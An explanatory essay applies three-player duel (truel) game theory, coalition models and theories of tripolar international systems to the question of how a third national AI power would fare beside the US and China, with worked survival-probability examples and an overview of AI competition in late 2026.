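# Three-player duels and strategic triangles as models of AI competition among three powers

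## What changes when there are three rivals instead of two

Several disciplines study contests among three rivals. Game theorists study the three-person duel. Sociologists, following Georg Simmel, study how two members of a group of three combine against the third, or how one profits from a quarrel between the other two. Scholars of international relations have written about the Cold War triangle of the United States, the Soviet Union and China, and argued over whether a world with three great powers is more prone to war than one with two. Most discussion of competition in artificial intelligence (AI), however, concerns only two countries, the United States and China.

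Models of three-way rivalry disagree on whether a third AI power would be safer or more exposed than the two leaders it joined, and on whether its arrival would make the overall contest calmer or more dangerous. In some models, the weakest player does well because the two stronger ones are busy with each other. In others, it is in mortal danger because the other two can gang up on it. Nobody built these models with AI in mind, and there seems to be no published work applying the three-person duel to AI. Any conclusions about AI powers drawn from the duel are therefore inferences, and they are only as good as the likeness between those powers and the players in the model.

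### What a third rival adds

Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, begin with an ordinary duel, in which neither player has a real decision to make because the only sensible strategy is to shoot at the opponent. They describe each player by marksmanship, the probability that a shot eliminates its target. If chance decides who fires next, a player with marksmanship *a* beats a player with marksmanship *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). A player who hits 80% of the time therefore beats one who hits 50% of the time in about 62% of duels. If the weaker player fires first and the two then alternate, the odds can reverse, and in this example the weaker player wins about 56% of the time.

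A third player gives each player a choice of target. Each can fire at one opponent, fire at the other, or fire into the air, which makes 27 possible combinations in a single round. Skill alone no longer determines a player's chances, which also depend on where the other two aim. Players have the most reason to eliminate the best shot among their opponents, and in some versions of the game the worst shot survives most often.

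Two of the three can also combine against the third. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, gives a numerical example that goes back to the political scientist Randall Schweller. Powers A, B and C have nine, six and three points of strength, and the winners of a war split the loser's points roughly in proportion to their own. If A and B destroy C, A ends with eleven points and B with seven. If A and C destroy B, A ends with thirteen and C with five. If B and C destroy A, B ends with twelve and C with six. B and C therefore both do best by joining forces against A, but C has a weaker incentive than B. B gains five points by choosing C over A as a partner, while C gains only one by choosing B over A, and A could easily offset that by offering C a larger share of B's points.

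With three players, one can also gain by doing nothing. In 2015 the mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a midsize town in southern Italy, faced two main challengers for re-election. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari, in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, ran an experiment with one challenger's volunteers. The volunteers canvassed with a positive message in a random third of the town's 55 precincts, attacked the mayor in another third, and did not canvass in the rest. The attack raised the other challenger's vote share by 3.7 percentage points, a gain of about 13% on that candidate's average. In an online experiment with an invented election, the candidate who was neither attacker nor target gained 17.1 points, while the attack barely hurt its target and reduced the attacker's support.

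In American primaries for Congress and for governor, Gandhi, Iorio and Urban (2016), in *Negative Advertising and Political Competition*, found that races with two candidates were more than twice as likely to produce a negative advertisement as races with more. Their explanation is that an attack also helps every opponent the attacker leaves alone. This is a reason to expect more restraint among three rivals than between two. It applies to AI only in part, because voters can punish a candidate for nastiness by moving to a rival, and nothing quite like that happens when one state wrecks another's data centres. But the attacker would still use up resources and risk retaliation, while the state that stayed out would also have one competitor fewer.

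### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a *player* is anyone whose choices affect the outcome, whether a person, a firm or a state. A *payoff* is the value a player puts on an outcome. It may be a number, such as a probability of survival, or only a place in a ranking. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if this holds after every possible history of play, which rules out threats that nobody would carry out.

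Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, assume that each player wants above all to survive, and after that wants as few surviving opponents as possible. Suppose three such players, who never miss, each fire once at the same moment. If all of them fire into the air, everyone lives, but this is not an equilibrium, because any one of them could have shot an opponent and survived with one fewer. If A shoots B, B shoots C and C shoots A, all three die. This is an equilibrium, because a player who alone chose differently would still die and would spare an opponent.

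Bossert and colleagues prove that without a binding agreement, restraint by all three players is never an equilibrium in any of the games they study, whether the players fire in turn or at the same time, for one round or several. They also show that restraint can be stable when the players fire at the same time and can make a binding agreement not to shoot.

The payoffs also matter. Players who care only about their own survival have no reason to attack in the single round above, because peace already gives them the best outcome they can get. The corresponding unknown in AI competition is whether a state wants to be safe or to be the only leading power.

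### Truel, triad, triangle and tripolarity

Writers on three-way rivalry use four similar words for different things. The loosest, *triad*, means any group of three actors in which two can combine against the third. Three parties in a parliament are a triad if any two make a majority, even though none of them expects to be wiped out.

A *truel* is a three-player duel, a game of elimination in which each player may shoot at either opponent or, in some versions, at nobody. The rules must specify the order of fire, the number of rounds and each player's marksmanship. Three hostile rivals are in a truel only if they can eliminate each other.

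Three states form a *strategic triangle* when the relationship between any two of them depends on how each gets on with the third. Motin notes that such triangles can form among any states, not only great powers, and under any distribution of power.

A *tripolar system* is an international system whose distribution of capability gives it exactly three *poles*, or states strong enough to count as great powers. Authors use different thresholds for that status. Motin uses political scientist John Mearsheimer's test, under which a great power must be able to seriously weaken the strongest state in an all-out conventional war, even if it loses, and must nowadays also have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. By this test, China, Russia and the United States are the three poles today, though other scholars count two poles or only one.

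The Cold War shows why the distinction between a strategic triangle and a tripolar system matters. The United States, the Soviet Union and China are the textbook case of a strategic triangle, and some authors also call the later Cold War tripolar. Motin disagrees because China had no nuclear force it could count on to survive an attack. If Motin is right, the history of the triangle can still teach us about diplomacy, but it is not evidence about whether tripolar systems are violent.

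If a third country acquired a leading AI developer, the distribution of capability would change, and one could reasonably call AI tripolar. The three countries would form a strategic triangle only if Washington and Beijing began to treat each other differently because of the newcomer, and they would be in a truel only if they could force one another out of the race. Russia is on Motin's list of poles but has no developer at the AI frontier, so the military and AI counts include different states.

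### AI competition in late 2026

American firms lead. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of companies in China produce competitive models. The best open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measured the lag on 3 December by finding when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score. That was 93 days earlier for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days earlier for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Labs may have reached those scores sooner with private models, so the real lag could be greater. No third country has a frontier developer. The French firm Mistral comes closest. Its Large 4 was the best model from outside the two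 countries in the independent tests reported in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing 2026), though it scored below open models from four Chinese companies. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan 2026) says that, after further training, Mistral reported a tie with China's GLM-5.3 at 41% on one test of coding agents, where Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

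Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world "currently bipolar". Everyone else with significant AI assets is for now a *middle power*, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) says that none of them can match American or Chinese capabilities alone. A *third AI power* would be an actor able to affect the outcome of the US–China competition independently of both. A good model is not enough for that, and a country can hardly act independently if another government can switch off its AI. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic cut off all foreign access to its two most advanced models. Washington later lifted the restriction, but Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, sees the episode as a reminder of how much the rest of the world depends on American decisions.

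It may also be wrong to treat each of the two existing powers as a single player. The American lead belongs to firms that compete with one another, and Segal finds no settled balance of power between those firms and the state. China's strength is spread over so many companies that, as Gul observes, the failure of one or two would not remove the country from the frontier. China may therefore not fit the truel's assumption that one good shot can eliminate a player.

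### What each model assumes and predicts

The two main views of tripolarity draw opposite conclusions from the fact that any two of three equal powers outweigh the third. R. Harrison Wagner, a political scientist, argued in 1986 that this keeps the peace. If A conquered B, C could never catch up, so C has to defend B, and A, foreseeing this, has little reason to attack. Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose added in 1989 that a two-power world is less stable because there is no third power to rescue the weaker one. Schweller claims that three-power systems are especially unstable. Motin, who sets out both views, agrees, because a power whose two rivals combine has no one to turn to for help.

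| Model | Takes as given | Predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Truel | Each player's marksmanship, the rules of fire, and a wish to be the last survivor | The best shot draws the most fire, and the worst shot can survive most often |
| Triad: coalitions | Three unequal strengths; two can join against one | The two weaker combine, which makes the weakest a sought-after ally |
| Triad: the rejoicing third | A conflict between two, and another party free to stay out | The party that stays out profits |
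| Strategic triangle | Friendly or hostile relations within each pair | The *pivot*, on good terms with two states that are hostile to each other, does best |
| Tripolar system: Wagner | Three roughly equal poles, each afraid of a victor's gains | The neutral pole rescues the victim, and no pole disappears |
| Tripolar system: Schweller | Three poles, with no spare ally for the odd one out | Instability, and a high risk of war among the poles |

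Much of the disagreement about the fate of the weakest player comes down to whether the players can make pacts. Amengual and Toral forbid them, so the two best shots in their truel cannot agree to eliminate the worst one before fighting each other. Theories of coalition start from the possibility of such an agreement. It would therefore matter a great deal to a third AI power whether Washington and Beijing could strike a bargain at its expense and trust each other to keep it.

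## How a three-person duel works and why the weakest can survive best

If the players cannot make pacts, school arithmetic is enough to solve a truel, or three-person duel, and the worst shot often has the best chance of surviving. This odd result made the game a popular puzzle before it became a subject of theory. Ferguson's *Choice of Weapons for the Truel* traces it to a puzzle book that C. Kinnaird published in 1946, in which three people with pistols fire at one another's balloons. In 1948 H. D. Larsen posed a version in the *American Mathematical Monthly* as a dart game, and L. Moser solved it. Martin Gardner brought the puzzle to a much wider audience in *Scientific American* in 1958 and in a 1961 book, where it is titled "The Triangular Duel".

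In the 1954 essay *Does the Fittest Necessarily Survive?*, the economist Martin Shubik used the game to ask what sort of person does best when everyone acts alone, and suggested that a weak country could benefit from a conflict between two stronger ones. Shubik coined the word "truel" in the 1960s. Kinnaird's players draw lots once for their places and then fire in rotation, while in Shubik's version the shooter is chosen at random before every shot. For players who hit 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, Shubik found survival chances of 29.6%, 33.3% and 37.0%, so the less accurate players were more likely to survive.

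The mathematician Marc Kilgour worked out the equilibria systematically in the 1970s. In *The simultaneous truel* (1971), he assumed that all three players fire at once, choosing only their targets, and care only about their own survival. In many cases this game has a single equilibrium, in which the poorest marksman has the greatest chance of survival. Kilgour's 1975 study dealt with players who fire in turn. Mastrakoulis and Kehagias (2024), in *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff*, proved that if players fire in turn and may not abstain, an equilibrium exists for any number of players, with strategies that depend only on the current position.

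### The duel at the end

When players fire one at a time, a truel with a single winner has to pass through a duel, so the duel comes first. Suppose the player who opens it hits with probability *x* and the opponent with probability *y*, and they alternate until one of them dies. Let *f* be the opener's chance of winning. With probability *x* the duel ends at once. Otherwise the opener gets another turn only if both players miss, which has probability (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), and the position is then exactly what it was at the start. So

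*f* = *x* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)*f*

and solving for *f* gives

*f* = *x*/(*x* + *y* − *xy*).

Firing first helps a bad marksman a great deal. Against an opponent who hits two times in three, a player who hits one time in three wins 3/7 of duels when firing first and only 1/7 when firing second. Against an opponent who never misses, the same player wins 1/3 of duels when firing first and none when firing second.

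Even so, shooting first can offset only a limited gap in accuracy. Amengual and Toral point out that a weaker player who shoots first is the favourite only if its accuracy is above *y*/(1 + *y*), where *y* is the opponent's accuracy. That threshold is 40% against an opponent who hits two times in three, and 50% against one who never misses.

### One truel, step by step

In *Quantum two and three person duels*, Flitney and Abbott work through an example before turning to quantum versions. Alice hits one time in three, Bob hits two times in three, and Charles never misses. They fire in that order, round after round, with unlimited ammunition, and any of them may fire into the air. Each wants to be the sole survivor.

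If all three are alive on Charles's turn, he can kill either opponent, but then faces a shot from the other. Alice would hit him one time in three and Bob two times in three, so he shoots Bob. Firing into the air would only let both of them act again before his next turn.

Bob can work this out too. If all three are alive on his turn, he will soon die unless he hits Charles now. Killing Alice or firing into the air would not save him, so he shoots at Charles.

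Now suppose Alice has begun by firing into the air. Two times in three, Bob kills Charles, and Alice opens a duel with Bob that she wins with probability 3/7. One time in three, Bob misses, Charles kills Bob, and Alice opens a duel with Charles that she wins with probability 1/3. Her chance of survival is therefore

(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63, or about 0.397.

Bob has to kill Charles and then win the duel with Alice, which has probability 2/3 × 4/7 = 8/21, or about 0.381. Charles never misses but has the lowest chance of surviving, because he needs Bob to miss him and then Alice to miss him, which has probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, or about 0.222.

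If Alice aims at somebody instead and misses, the game goes on just as if she had fired into the air. If she hits Bob, Charles kills her. If she hits Charles, Bob gets the first shot in the duel that follows, and Alice wins only 1/7 of the time.

| Alice's first shot | Her chance if it hits | Her chance if it misses | Her chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | – | – | 25/63 ≈ 0.397 |
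| At Charles | 1/7 | 25/63 | (1/3 × 1/7) + (2/3 × 25/63) = 59/189 ≈ 0.312 |
| At Bob | 0 | 25/63 | 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189 ≈ 0.265 |

Missing costs Alice nothing. It is hitting that does the damage, even when the victim is the most dangerous man in the game.

### Two advantages of the worst shot

Alice's lead has two causes. One is that nobody aims at her while all three are alive, because Bob and Charles would each rather face her than the other in the final duel. *Truel in the Sun* (2020), a summary of a 1997 article by Kilgour and Steven Brams, gives the reasoning for truels in which the players take turns and must fire at someone. The choice of target matters only if the shot hits, and then the shooter is better off having removed the opponent it would less like to fight. This holds whatever the other players do, so Bob and Charles don't need to guess each other's intentions before shooting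 at each other.

The other cause is the firing order. Whenever Bob or Charles kills the other, Alice has the next turn, so she shoots first in the final duel.

Her chances of survival fall sharply if she loses either advantage. If Bob and Charles both aimed at her, she would die in the first round. If they fought each other as before but the winner then had the first shot at her, she would survive only about 9.5% of the time (2/3 × 1/7).

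### Changing the order of fire

Firing in the order Alice, Bob, Charles also helps Alice because Charles must survive a shot from Bob before he can fire. Kinnaird's lottery removes this handicap. In this example, Alice and Bob are somewhat better shots, hitting 50% and 80% of the time, and Charles still never misses. Alice's best strategy is again to fire into the air until Bob or Charles is dead.

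Bob and Charles are now equally likely to get the first shot at each other. If Charles gets it, Bob dies. If Bob gets it, he kills Charles 80% of the time, and otherwise Charles kills him. Charles therefore wins their fight with probability (1/2 × 1) + (1/2 × 1/5) = 3/5, and Bob wins it with probability 2/5. Alice then fires first at the winner, and beats Charles with probability 1/2 or Bob with probability 5/9. Charles survives the whole duel with probability 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10, and Bob with probability 2/5 × 4/9 = 8/45. Alice survives with the remaining probability of 47/90, or about 52%.

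Under Shubik's rule, chance also picks the shooter in the final duel. Alice still has a lead, but it is smaller because she can no longer count on the first shot in that duel.

| Rule, for the same three players | Charles (100%) | Bob (80%) | Alice (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order: Alice, Bob, Charles | 0.100 | 0.356 | 0.544 |
| Lots decide the order once (Kinnaird) | 0.300 | 0.178 | 0.522 |
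| Chance picks every shooter (Shubik) | 0.290 | 0.348 | 0.362 |
| Chance picks every shooter and every target | 0.435 | 0.348 | 0.217 |

The weakest player's lead is less secure than the table suggests. With the accuracies of the first example (1/3, 2/3 and 1), Shubik's rule gives Alice a 29% chance of survival, Bob 33% and Charles 37.5%, so the more accurate players again do better. To lead, a player as weak as Alice must shoot first as well as be ignored by its rivals. States have no assigned turns, so Shubik's version is probably the better guide to a contest among AI powers.

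### The truel as a Markov chain

Amengual and Toral (2005), in *A Markov chain analysis of truels*, model the game as a Markov chain, which is a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, where those probabilities depend only on the present state. Under Shubik's rule there are seven states: all three players alive, three possible pairs, and three possible winners. Once the chain reaches a winner, it stays there. If the players take turns, each state must also include who fires next.

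The third row of the table shows how this works. While all three are alive and each fires at its strongest opponent, a single turn can go three ways. With probability 1/3, Charles is the shooter and kills Bob. With probability (0.8 + 0.5)/3, or 0.433, Bob or Alice is the shooter and kills Charles. With the remaining probability of 0.233 nobody dies and the chain stays where it is. Those empty turns only prolong the game, so Bob is the first to die with probability 0.333/0.767 = 0.435 and Charles with probability 0.565. Alice is never first. When chance picks every shooter, she wins 1/3 of duels against Charles and 0.385 of duels against Bob, which gives her

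(0.435 × 0.333) + (0.565 × 0.385) = 0.362.

The same steps work for any accuracies. Write *s* for the strongest player's marksmanship, *m* for the middle player's and *w* for the weakest's. Their chances of survival under Shubik's rule are then

- strongest: *s*²/[(*s* + *w*)(*s* + *m* + *w*)]
- middle: *m*/(*s* + *m* + *w*)
- weakest: *w*(2*s* + *w*)/[(*s* + *w*)(*s* + *m* + *w*)].

Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* compares this with a game in which players choose their targets at random and each player's chance of winning is proportional to its marksmanship. The middle player's chance is the same in both games. In the example, intelligent targeting lowers Charles's chance by 14.5 percentage points and raises Alice's by the same amount.

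It also follows that Alice should not fire into the air under Shubik's rule. Her overall chance of survival is an average of her chances in the two duels she might end up in. Killing Charles takes her straight to the duel with Bob, where her chances are better, and does not worsen her place in the order of fire.

Amengual and Toral showed that these strategies form an equilibrium by calculating the outcome for all eight combinations of targets. Suppose Charles and Bob both begin by aiming at Alice, while she aims at Bob. She can raise her chance of survival from 7.2% to 8.5% by aiming at Charles instead. Bob then switches from Alice to Charles, which raises his chance from 48.1% to 54.1%, and Charles responds by switching from Alice to Bob, which raises his from 24.2% to 29.0%. After that, nobody can gain by changing target alone. Amengual and Toral found that every starting combination leads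 to this same equilibrium.

The equilibrium is bad for Bob and Charles, the two better shots. If they both fired at Alice first while she fired at Charles, Charles would survive with probability 43.4% instead of 29.0%, and Bob with probability 48.1% instead of 34.8%. But each does better by firing at the other first, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, and Alice benefits from it.

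### When to fire into the air

If the players fire in turn from worst to best, the Markov chain analysis reproduces what Kilgour had found in 1975. The two better shots always fire at each other. The weakest either joins in against the strongest or fires into the air, depending on the sign of

*g* = *s*²(1 − *m*)²(1 − *w*) − *m*²*w* − *sm*(1 − *mw*).

If *g* is positive, the weakest fires at the strongest. If it is negative, the weakest fires into the air.

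The formula is much simpler if the strongest player never misses. With *s* = 1, the weakest should fire into the air when *m* is greater than (1 − *m*)²(1 − *w*). This always holds if the middle player hits more than about 38% of the time, regardless of the weakest player's accuracy. A middle player that accurate has a fair chance of removing the strongest without help, and would be dangerous for the weakest to face without the first shot.

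If Bob is a poor enough shot, Alice can do better by helping him and firing at Charles. For example, if Bob hits only 20% of the time and Alice 10%, she survives with probability 16.5% if she fires at Charles and 15.1% if she fires into the air. Ferguson therefore goes too far in writing that the weakest player always fires into the ground until only one opponent is left, although this is right for the accuracies in Ferguson's own example.

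### Whether it pays to be a bad shot

The weakest player survives best in some threesomes, but bad shots do not necessarily do well on average. Toral and Amengual imagined a competition among random groups of three drawn from a population with accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under Shubik's rule, perfect shots win most often. When the players fire in turn from worst to best, players with an accuracy of about 0.57 win most often, so a mediocre player does better than either extreme.

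The best shots do worse in larger groups, since everyone else fires at the best player left. In Amengual and Toral's simulations of Shubik's rule with four players, the players who win most often have an accuracy between 0.35 and 0.45. That accuracy falls towards zero as the number of players rises to 50.

The weakest player's advantage also depends on eliminated players staying out of the game. Amengual and Toral tried a version in which the players hold rival opinions, and a successful shot converts the target to the shooter's opinion. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the strongest player's opinion prevails 38.6% of the time, the middle player's 37.8% and the weakest player's only about 23%. An early success gives one opinion two of the three players. If a state could take over and use a beaten rival's resources, this version would describe the contest better than the ordinary truel.

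Ferguson lets the players choose their accuracy instead of assigning it. They choose one after another before the shooting starts, each seeing the earlier choices, and no two can pick exactly the same value. Under Shubik's rule, the first player chooses 50%, the second chooses 100%, and the third chooses just under 50%. Their chances of winning are about 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12, respectively. The third player could have chosen almost perfect accuracy, but is more likely to win as the worst shot of the three.

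The players choose differently if they will fire in turn from worst to best. The first chooses an accuracy of about 20%, the second about 47%, and the third 100%. The third player has to survive one shot from each of the others, but its chance of doing so is 0.80 × 0.53, or about 42%, which is the best chance of the three.

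## When the weakest does not survive best

If its rivals ignore it, the weakest player in a truel reaches the final duel, but it still has to win that duel. In Kinnaird's game, where the players draw lots once to set the firing order, a player who hits 50% of the time survives more often than opponents who hit 80% and 100% of the time. Against the same opponents, a player who hits 10% of the time survives least often.

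### A wide gap in accuracy

Let Alice's accuracy be *w*. As before, she fires into the air until Bob (80%) or Charles (100%) is dead, and Charles wins their fight with probability 3/5. Alice then has the first shot at the winner. She beats Charles with probability *w*, since she gets only one shot, and by the duel formula she beats Bob with probability *w*/(0.8 + 0.2*w*). Her chance of survival is therefore

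(3/5)*w* + (2/5) × *w*/(0.8 + 0.2*w*).

With *w* = 0.1 this comes to 0.060 + 0.049, or about 0.11. Charles survives with probability 3/5 × 0.9 = 0.54 and Bob with probability 2/5 × 0.878 = 0.35. Alice still has both her old advantages, but she would very probably lose either duel she might face.

Her chance of survival equals Charles's, which is (3/5)(1 − *w*), when 6*w*² + 31*w* = 12, so *w* is about 0.36. At that accuracy she and Charles each survive about 38% of the time and Bob about 23%.

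Alice needs to be a better shot than that under Shubik's rule, where chance picks every shooter. Archetti (2011), in *Survival of the Weakest in N-Person Duels and the Maintenance of Variation*, gives the exact conditions. If *s* and *m* are again the accuracies of the strongest and middle players, the weakest is the most likely to survive when *w* is greater than both (√2 − 1)*s* (about 0.41*s*) and *m*/2 − *s* + √(*s*² + *m*²/4). Against Bob and Charles, the second condition is stricter and requires an accuracy above about 0.48.

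| Rule | Charles (100%) | Bob (80%) | Alice (10%) | Alice would lead above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order: Alice, Bob, Charles | 0.180 | 0.702 | 0.118 | 0.40 |
| Lots decide the order once (Kinnaird) | 0.540 | 0.351 | 0.109 | 0.36 |
| Chance picks every shooter (Shubik) | 0.478 | 0.421 | 0.100 | 0.48 |

The rule makes a big difference to Bob and Charles but hardly any to Alice. Under Shubik's rule, the weakest player is usually not the favourite to survive. For three accuracies picked at random between 0 and 1, Toral and Amengual's formulas make the strongest player the favourite in about 52% of cases, the weakest in 28% and the middle player in 19%.

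### Bad aim and good defences

The weakest player's advantage also depends on knowing whom to shoot at. *Truels and strategies for survival* (Dorraki, Allison and Abbott, 2019) simulated a truel with a fixed firing order in which the two better shots fire at each other as usual, while the weakest picks one of them at random, perhaps because it doesn't know how good they are. The weakest player still had the best chance of surviving, but only for a narrow range of accuracies.

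In the first example of the last section, the players hit one time in three, two times in three and every time. Alice had the best chance of survival, 25/63 or about 40%, if she fired into the air. If she fires at random instead, her chance drops to 29%, the lowest of the three. Bob's chance is then 25/63, and Charles's is 31%.

So far a player's accuracy has had no effect on how hard it is to hit. Archetti changes this by subtracting a fraction of the target's accuracy from the shooter's. Under Shubik's rule, Charles, Bob and Alice, with accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, survived with probabilities of 29%, 35% and 36%. If the fraction is one fifth, Charles hits Bob with probability 1 − 0.16 = 0.84, and Alice hits Charles with probability 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. It is still best for each player to fire at its strongest opponent, but the chances of survival become 36%, 35% and 29%. A fairly modest link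 between attack and defence is therefore enough to make the strongest player the most likely to survive. This matters when comparing the players to states, because a state that is good at breaking into its rivals' systems is probably better than average at protecting its own.

### Firing at the same moment

If all three players fire at once, a very weak player can do extremely well. Suppose, as before, that Alice hits one time in ten. Charles fires at Bob and kills him, while Bob and Alice both fire at Charles, who survives with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Alice is therefore the only survivor of the first volley 82% of the time. Otherwise she faces Charles, who never misses, so the best she can do is hit him as he kills her. Charles is the sole survivor about 16% of the time, and nobody survives about 2% of the time.

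Alice would come out ahead even if she could not hit anything at all, by 80% to 20%. (Strictly speaking, Bob is doomed here and has no reason to care where he aims. If Charles's accuracy is a shade below 1, Bob has a slim chance of surviving and a reason to aim at Charles, and the figures barely change.)

This fits Kilgour's general finding that the poorest marksman often survives best when everyone fires together. When players fire one at a time, the fight between the two best shots always leaves one of them to face the weakest, whereas simultaneous fire often eliminates both. The prospects of a third power that is far behind would therefore depend heavily on whether the two leaders could disable each other in a single exchange.

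### The number of rounds

The players in these examples had unlimited ammunition. Bossert and colleagues study truels with a fixed number of rounds, in which every player is a perfect shot. As before, each player cares first about surviving and then about having few surviving opponents. Since a player's two opponents shoot equally well, Bossert and colleagues break the tie by giving each player an *antagonist*, the opponent it would rather see eliminated.

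Suppose the players fire in a fixed order for only one round. The first player usually fires into the air, because if it kills one opponent, the other will kill it. The second player then shoots the third, who would otherwise have the last shot and could kill without fear of retaliation, so the first two players survive.

The one exception arises when the first player is the antagonist of both others. The second player can then hold its fire, because it knows the third will kill the first. The first player will die whatever it does, so it shoots the opponent it likes less, and the other opponent kills it.

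With two or more rounds, exactly one player survives, and all the shooting happens in the first two rounds. If one player is nobody's antagonist, that player survives. It is protected because the other two dislike each other more, as Alice was protected by her bad marksmanship. If the first player's antagonist is the second, the second's is the third, and the third's is the first, the third player survives when the number of rounds is even and the first survives when it is odd.

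When the players fire simultaneously for a fixed number of rounds, two or more, nobody survives. Any two players left after the first round will shoot each other in the next.

The fighting may never start if there is no last round. As *Truel in the Sun* explains, three perfect shots with unlimited ammunition who fire in a fixed order have no reason to kill anyone, because whoever does so is the next to die. Kilgour and Brams concluded that an indefinite number of rounds can deter players from trying to get the last shot. They also warned that the best strategy can be very sensitive to small changes in the rules. In a technology race, a belief that the race is about to end could have much the same effect as a known last round, so rivals may be at risk of fighting without knowing it.

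### When surviving together is good enough

Alice, Bob and Charles also had unlimited ammunition, but they fought because each wanted to be the sole survivor and valued peace no more than dying.

*On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (Kehagias, 2023) studies two players who each receive one unit of payoff for every turn they stay alive and nothing for killing the other. Future turns count for somewhat less than present ones. In each turn, either or both may shoot. If both always shoot, neither can gain by stopping alone. Never shooting is also an equilibrium, and both players are better off in it. For example, if each hits half the time and a turn is worth 90% of the one before it, constant shooting gives each player only 42% of the payoff from never shooting.

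A player whose opponent never shoots neither gains nor loses by shooting at it. Kehagias shows that peace is more stable if both players will answer any shot by shooting for the rest of the game. A truce with a fixed end date does not work, because each player would rather start shooting one turn before it ends, while the other is still holding its fire.

The truel can include the same kind of payoff. Flitney and Abbott allow surviving with others to be worth something, though never more than surviving alone. In their example, the players have accuracies of 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose that lasting peace is worth a fraction *u* of sole survival, and that the first shot by anyone starts the fight described in the last section. Each player can then compare *u* with what it would get by shooting first.

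- Charles would shoot Bob and win unless Alice hit him with her next shot, so he has a 2/3 chance.
- Bob would shoot at Charles and win with probability 8/21, or about 0.38.
- Alice would also shoot at Charles, and would survive with probability 59/189, or about 0.31.

Peace therefore requires Charles to value it at least two thirds as much as sole survival, while Bob and Alice would accept it at a much lower value. Charles had the worst prospects in a fight already under way, but he has the most to gain by starting one. A strong player that everyone expects to be the common target has good reason to want peace, but also to strike early if it thinks peace will fail.

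The computer scientist Donald Knuth argued in the early 1970s that a player who passes in a truel gives an opponent concerned only with survival no reason to shoot back, though an opponent who wants to be the sole survivor still has reason to shoot. Knuth's paper also argued that passing is the best strategy for everyone if and only if there are three players. Chow (1996), in *Archive discussion*, a message to an internet newsgroup, found this argument unsatisfactory and reported that Knuth agreed the paper was seriously flawed.

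### When the two strongest hold their fire

Even when all three players care only about being the sole survivor, the two best shots can sometimes avoid fighting each other and force the weakest to shoot instead, without any agreement.

Suppose Alice hits 80% of the time, Bob 90% and Charles always. They fire in the order Bob, Charles, Alice, and if three players in a row fire into the air, the game ends and everyone gets nothing. In the usual equilibrium, Bob starts by shooting at Charles, and Alice has an 81.5% chance of winning, compared with 16.5% for Bob and 2% for Charles.

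In another equilibrium, Bob and Charles both begin by firing into the air. Alice then has to shoot at someone, because a third pass would end the game. She chooses her target at random, aiming at Bob 82% of the time and at Charles 18%. If she kills Bob, Charles kills her and wins. If she kills Charles, Bob gets the first shot in the final duel. Alice's chance of winning falls to 8.2% and Charles's rises to 75.3%, while Bob's stays at 16.5%.

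Alice sometimes aims at Bob, even though hitting him means her certain death, because missing him can help her. If she aims at Bob and misses, he fires at Charles about 45% of the time, which starts the fight she wants. If she aims at Charles and misses, Bob fires into the air again and she is back where she started. These probabilities leave her equally well off whether she aims at Bob or Charles.

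In both cases all three players are alive and it is Bob's turn, so Bob can tell the cases apart only by remembering whom Alice shot at. The standard analyses of the truel consider only strategies that ignore past shots, which rules out this equilibrium.

This result also depends on the order of fire. With the three-pass rule, it holds only if the two better shots both act before Alice. If she went first, she could pass safely, since Bob and Charles would then have to fight or get nothing. Without a limit on passes, the order no longer matters as long as Alice is accurate enough, because Bob and Charles can respond to each of her passes by passing themselves.

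Alice must be a fairly good shot in any case, and an accuracy above 50% is enough. Charles is relying on her to kill Bob, so he cannot exploit her this way if she can barely hit anything.

Bob is a weaker point of the arrangement because his chance of winning is exactly the same as in the ordinary fight, so he gains nothing by going along with Charles. If he sometimes opens by shooting at Charles, the result is still an equilibrium, with odds for Alice and Charles somewhere between the two extremes. There is no mathematical reason to favour any one of these equilibria over the others. Their existence means that a weak player cannot count on its two stronger rivals fighting each other, even if they cannot make a pact.

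### Agreements that someone can enforce

A different branch of game theory assumes that players can make binding agreements. Bossert and colleagues use this approach to find the *core* of the same truels among perfect shots. The core is the set of outcomes that no player could improve on alone and no group could improve on for all its members by acting together.

| Truel among perfect shots | Survivors without agreements | Survivors in the core |
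|---|---|---|
| In turn, one round | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| In turn, several rounds | 1 | 1, or the core is empty |
| All at once, one round | 0 or 1 | 3, or in some cases also 1 |
| All at once, several rounds | 0 | 3, or in some cases also 1 |

Peace among all three is in the core only when they fire at the same moment. If they take turns, the first two can agree that the first will shoot the third and that the killing will stop there. The third dies before it can act, and both partners prefer this result to peace. If everyone fires at once, two players can't promise each other safety, because their victim may shoot one of them. Pacts against a third player are therefore much less attractive when that player can hit back before it dies. Nuclear states want weapons that would survive a first strike for the same reason.

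The smaller number in the last two rows comes from a looser definition of the core, under which a lone survivor is also stable if it is nobody's antagonist. The core is empty when the first player to shoot is the antagonist of both other players, which means that every possible outcome leaves some player or group able to do better.

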